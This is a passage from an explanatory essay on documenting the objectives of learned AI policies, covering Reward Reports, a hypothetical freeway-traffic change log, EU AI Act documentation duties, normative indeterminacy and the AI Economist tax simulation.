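Here $v_t$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 m/s, $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between subscribed car $i$ and the car ahead, $h_{\max}$ is 1 second and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A car following at half a second adds a penalty of 0.05, so 20 such cars add the same penalty as slowing the traffic by 1 m/s. Someone who thinks this undervalues a safe distance can challenge the value of $\alpha$. The report attributes the parameters to an agreement among stakeholders but gives no reason for choosing 0.1.

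### What the change log adds to a model card

A model card, a widely used form of AI documentation, describes a trained model's recommended uses and its measured performance. It usually captures one moment. The traffic example's change log covers eight months:

- **October 2020:** The designers draft the report from simulation results.
- **January 2021:** Caltrans puts the policy on the road and agrees to six-weekly reviews with Oakland and Berkeley.
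- **February:** The policy earns less reward than the simulator predicted. The team extends the simulated stretch of freeway from 500 to 800 metres and retrains the policy.
- **April:** Caltrans reports that the policy holds back diesel vehicles. Officials start to track these vehicles separately but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased.
- **May:** The new figures show far fewer diesel vehicles using the exit. Nobody acts.
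- **June:** Residents of Emeryville, the next city to the west, complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Caltrans traces the problem to the policy through the log, and the agencies set up a task force.

The log let officials connect a complaint in June to a behaviour they had noticed in April. It also shows how they missed the harm. Their figures covered only the area up to the exit, so a drop in diesel vehicles there could look like an improvement. The vehicles had moved to Emeryville, but only Oakland and Berkeley had a right to contest the policy.

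The report lists several update triggers, including a security breach, a new city ordinance and a change in the mix of cars, but Caltrans and the two cities have to agree on what counts as a "significant" shift in the figures. A fixed trigger, such as a 20% fall in any class of vehicle, would have helped because it could have forced a decision in May.

Designers also need to record what they rejected. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues ask for the features and reward measures that designers turned down. In February, the traffic team had two explanations for the simulation gap: the simulated drivers were unrealistic, or the simulated road was too short. The team kept the driver settings because those matched data from 2019. If the gap returns, a later engineer will know which explanation to revisit.

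Keeping such a document accurate takes work. Even this invented report has conflicting dates for the diesel problem, with the February entry given in one part and April in the log.

### How far the format has spread

Gilbert and colleagues published four example reports with the format and opened a repository for others to contribute. They wrote all four reports themselves, so the examples are weak evidence that others have adopted the format.

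The Reward Report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, is the most useful because it reconstructs a real history from 1997 to 2015. At one point the site made new users rate 15 films before it recommended any. This took them 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished, so the designers replaced the requirement. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 on its report, but in the report on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, they left the entries on limitations and on the validity of the evaluation blank. Outsiders can't complete a Reward Report if the developer hasn't published the answers.

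Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, criticise Reward Reports for not tracking performance on key measures over time, and suggest pairing them with standard benchmarks. Gilbert helped to design the Reward Reports format.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires some of this documentation for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a provider's technical file must include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, "what the system is designed to optimise for", the foreseeable unintended outcomes, why the performance metrics are appropriate, the changes made over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. This covers much of a Reward Report. The annex doesn't require the provider to record the objectives it rejected or to name those who can contest the one it chose.

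The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had set outer limits of December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Article 113 of the amended Act gives the dates that bind providers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Smaller companies may file a simplified form, which certifying bodies must accept.

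Many of the systems described so far fall outside these duties. A video recommender is probably not high-risk under the Act. The documentation article doesn't directly apply to cars, so vehicle law, such as the UN driving rules, governs them instead. A sepsis treatment policy sold as a medical device would probably be covered.

Suppose the provider of such a policy writes that the policy optimises survival at 90 days because doctors care most about survival. That states an objective and a rationale, but the provider doesn't have to show that patients agree, or that it considered a reward that distinguishes full recovery from severe brain damage. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to manage risks, might reveal the problem. But the technical file exists to show regulators and certifying bodies that the system complies, and patients have no part in approving its goal.

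Compulsory documents can also become a formality. Since 1970, US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects. Mehta and colleagues argue that these statements often served to justify a project's effects rather than to hold anyone accountable for them. They find similar weaknesses in rules for algorithms. A Canadian questionnaire relies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high. In China, companies describe their algorithms in short answers. Two researchers who read part of the filing from Weibo, a social network, found it so general that an outsider could have guessed it.

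### Whether "safe" has a meaning before people agree on one

Suppose the diesel task force has to decide how much noise in Emeryville is acceptable in return for a smoother freeway. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that such questions may have no answer to measure until the people affected work one out.

They distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under uncertainty, the system lacks information that it could in principle learn, such as how often people step into the road at a crossing. Under indeterminacy, no standard or consensus exists yet, so the specification stays incomplete however much data the system collects. They treat the meaning of "safe" as indeterminate. A car that drives very defensively may be safe for its passengers and still disrupt a junction for everyone else, and counting collisions doesn't establish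 whether "safe" covers only the passengers or everyone at the junction.

Dobbe and colleagues trace the dispute to an old puzzle about vagueness. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers think there is an exact number, although nobody knows it. Others think no such number exists, and others think each community sets the boundary by how it uses the word. Each view has a counterpart in AI design. People who believe in a hidden answer try to learn people's preferences, those who deny that one exists may refuse a system that forces different values onto one scale, and those who look to usage adopt a definition of fairness and test for it. Dobbe and colleagues find all three approaches incomplete, because behaviour can be hard to observe without surveillance, refusal alone doesn't produce a better system, and someone still has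 to pick the definition of fairness.

They also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par if people can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose people must choose between a quiet street and a commute that is ten minutes shorter. If the two were equal in value, shortening the commute by one more minute would make it the better option. Many people would still be torn, so the two aren't equal. A reward function can't represent parity because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

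Dobbe and colleagues apply Chang's idea, which concerned a single person's choices, to groups with unequal power. They want designers to seek out dissent at every stage, from defining the problem to running the system. They also ask whether people can leave the system after release (exit) or get it changed (voice). An Emeryville resident has no exit, because the diesel vehicles use her street whether or not her own car subscribes. If disagreement persists, Dobbe and colleagues want to keep open the option of not building the system.

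The opposing view, as they describe it, is that of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Defenders of this view can point out that a running system makes trade-offs whether or not anyone has deliberated. The cap on delivery robots' incidents implied a weight for each incident, even if nobody calculated it. The freeway policy trades noise against time even if people refuse to put the two on one scale, so defenders can argue that an estimate of what people want is better than an accidental number. A system could also learn from votes and complaints, since these are forms of behaviour.

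Chang suggests that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts that this is necessary. People have long relied on ordinary decision software that can't recognise hard choices, and picking arbitrarily is sometimes permissible. A car travelling at 20 m/s also has no time to wait for human input.

The best reply available to Dobbe and colleagues is that learning everyone's preferences, even perfectly, doesn't determine which rule should be used to combine them. Suppose the freeway policy saves each of 900 drivers a minute a day, and each of 100 residents would give up eight minutes a day to avoid the noise. A majority vote favours the policy, as does adding up the minutes (900 to 800). A rule that protects whoever loses most rejects it, as does one that counts residents' losses double because they never agreed to the experiment.

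Preference data alone is therefore not enough to make the decision. Deliberation isn't sufficient either, because people who still disagree at the end of a meeting need a rule for deciding, usually a vote or an official's decision. Not building the system would also leave some people worse off, in this case the 900 drivers. The case for involving affected people is strongest where they have to choose the rule for combining preferences, and weaker where a survey or a traffic count would answer the question.

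### Choosing taxes in a simulated economy

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues reject the idea that a government could avoid the argument by letting a simulation find the best public policy. In their traffic example, an operator could "figure out" the right reward for driving in a city by adjusting routes and prices, instead of waiting for people to boycott a service or change the zoning laws. They object that no operator has a complete list of what matters to a city, and that people use boycotts and new laws to express values nobody has yet specified.

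*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea in detail, using a simulated economy of 4 or 10 workers on a grid. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on skill. Each worker learns to maximise a utility that rises with money and falls with labour. A planner, also a learning program, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten simulated years. Each rate can be set from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%, which gives 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules. The government shares the revenue equally among the workers.

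The team first tested the method on a one-step economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax. The planner found nearly the same rates as the formula. In the more complex economy, it outperformed the formula by 8% or 12% with four workers and by 2% or 8.6% with ten, depending on the definition of social welfare.

The simulation also showed effects that a simple formula misses. High earners learned to bunch their income into certain years to pay less tax. When the rate rose on a bracket that only the most skilled worker reached, she bought less wood and stone from the two least skilled workers, which made them poorer. Such findings would be useful to a legislature even if it distrusted the exact numbers.

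Zheng and colleagues, rather than the planner, defined social welfare, and they used two definitions. One is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities in which someone with 10 coins counts ten times as much as someone with 100. The other multiplies total income by a measure of equality based on the Gini index. The choice of definition affected which existing tax looked better. Saez's tax always beat a version of the US federal schedule under the first definition, but the federal schedule often won under the second.

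The second definition sounds balanced, but it contains a strong value choice. For four people with $C_1$ to $C_4$ coins, from poorest to richest, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} = 2C_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}C_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}C_3 + 0 \cdot C_4$$

If the richest person's money doubled while everyone else's stayed the same, measured welfare wouldn't change. Some people would defend that, but few would guess it from the measure's name.

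An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than an untaxed market. Equality multiplied by productivity is therefore 31% higher. Someone who cared only about productivity would see an 11% loss and prefer no tax.

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real-world policy. The simulated workers are few and fully rational, and they can't emigrate, vote or lobby. The researchers also warn that someone could use a larger version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system's result. A bigger simulation would make the workers more realistic, but people would still have to choose the objective. In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a follow-up on AI policymaking in simulated economies, the researchers again supply the planner's reward, which is a measure of social welfare.

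### Who could hold the decision

Someone therefore has to choose the objective, and each candidate has drawbacks:

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | They know the system and can act quickly | They may profit from the answer, and the public can't vote them out |
| Regulators | They have a public mandate and can bind every company | They are slow, and may come to depend on the industry for expertise |
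| Courts | They are independent and can award compensation | They usually act after the harm, and cases are expensive |
| Affected groups | They notice harms that others miss | Participation takes time, and organised groups can dominate |

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match branches of US law to the kinds of feedback described at the start. They assign control feedback to antitrust law, because a company that steers a whole city's cars could decide who gets to use the roads. A court could treat the fleet as a common carrier, which must serve everyone on fair terms. A record of rejected specifications would help show whether a less restrictive design was available.

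They assign behavioural feedback to liability law. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm regardless of its intent, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to prevent harm it should have foreseen. Engineers often can't foresee what a policy will learn, which makes negligence hard to prove. A Reward Report makes more harms foreseeable and helps a court divide the blame. If a fleet learns to game a neighbourhood's traffic signals, the fault may lie with designers who didn't document the behaviour, city planners who read about it and approved the fleet anyway, or managers who hid the report.

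Domain feedback falls under administrative law, which governs public agencies and requires them to give reasons for serious decisions. Gilbert and colleagues imagine an agency that buys a learned policy for closing businesses during an epidemic. The officials don't understand the technical choices, and the vendor lacks their expertise in public health. Documentation would show which decisions the agency had handed over.

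These matches are a helpful starting point but too simple. Some pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high through behavioural feedback, yet the harm is a matter for competition law. The Emeryville residents can demand reasons because Caltrans is a public agency. Private navigation apps had a similar effect when they sent drivers through the town of Los Gatos and jammed its streets, but a private company doesn't generally owe residents the reasons an agency does.

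Liability also gives companies a motive to record less. If Caltrans were a private operator, its April entry about diesel vehicles would be evidence that it could have foreseen the harm in June. A company that records a safer design it rejected gives the same kind of evidence to anyone who sues it. Legislators could counter this by letting courts presume negligence when the record is missing.

Trade secrecy also discourages detailed disclosure. Competitors can learn from a detailed reward what a company has discovered, and video makers can learn exactly how to get promoted. Companies can give regulators the full report and the public a summary, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator, and a summary can be as uninformative as Weibo's filing. At a minimum, the summary could name the objective, the groups it affects and the person who approved it, none of which would help a competitor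 much.

Wider participation takes more time. US agencies had to respond to every comment on an environmental impact statement. Mehta and colleagues report that the comments and replies in one 1977 statement filled 15 pages, while a project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. In the traffic example, the task force has up to two regular meetings, or about twelve weeks, to recommend a change, and diesel vehicles keep using Emeryville's streets in the meantime.

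Some decisions can't wait even a day, so people have to settle in advance who will make them. During South Australia's 2016 blackout, the grid automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria and overloaded the link between them. Gilbert and colleagues report that it was unclear how the market's rules applied in abnormal conditions, and that communication between operators and generators broke down. For the freeway exit, the agencies could agree before launch that any of the three cities may suspend the policy while officials investigate. Emeryville would then not have to wait for the task force, but drivers would lose the smoother traffic until the investigation ended.
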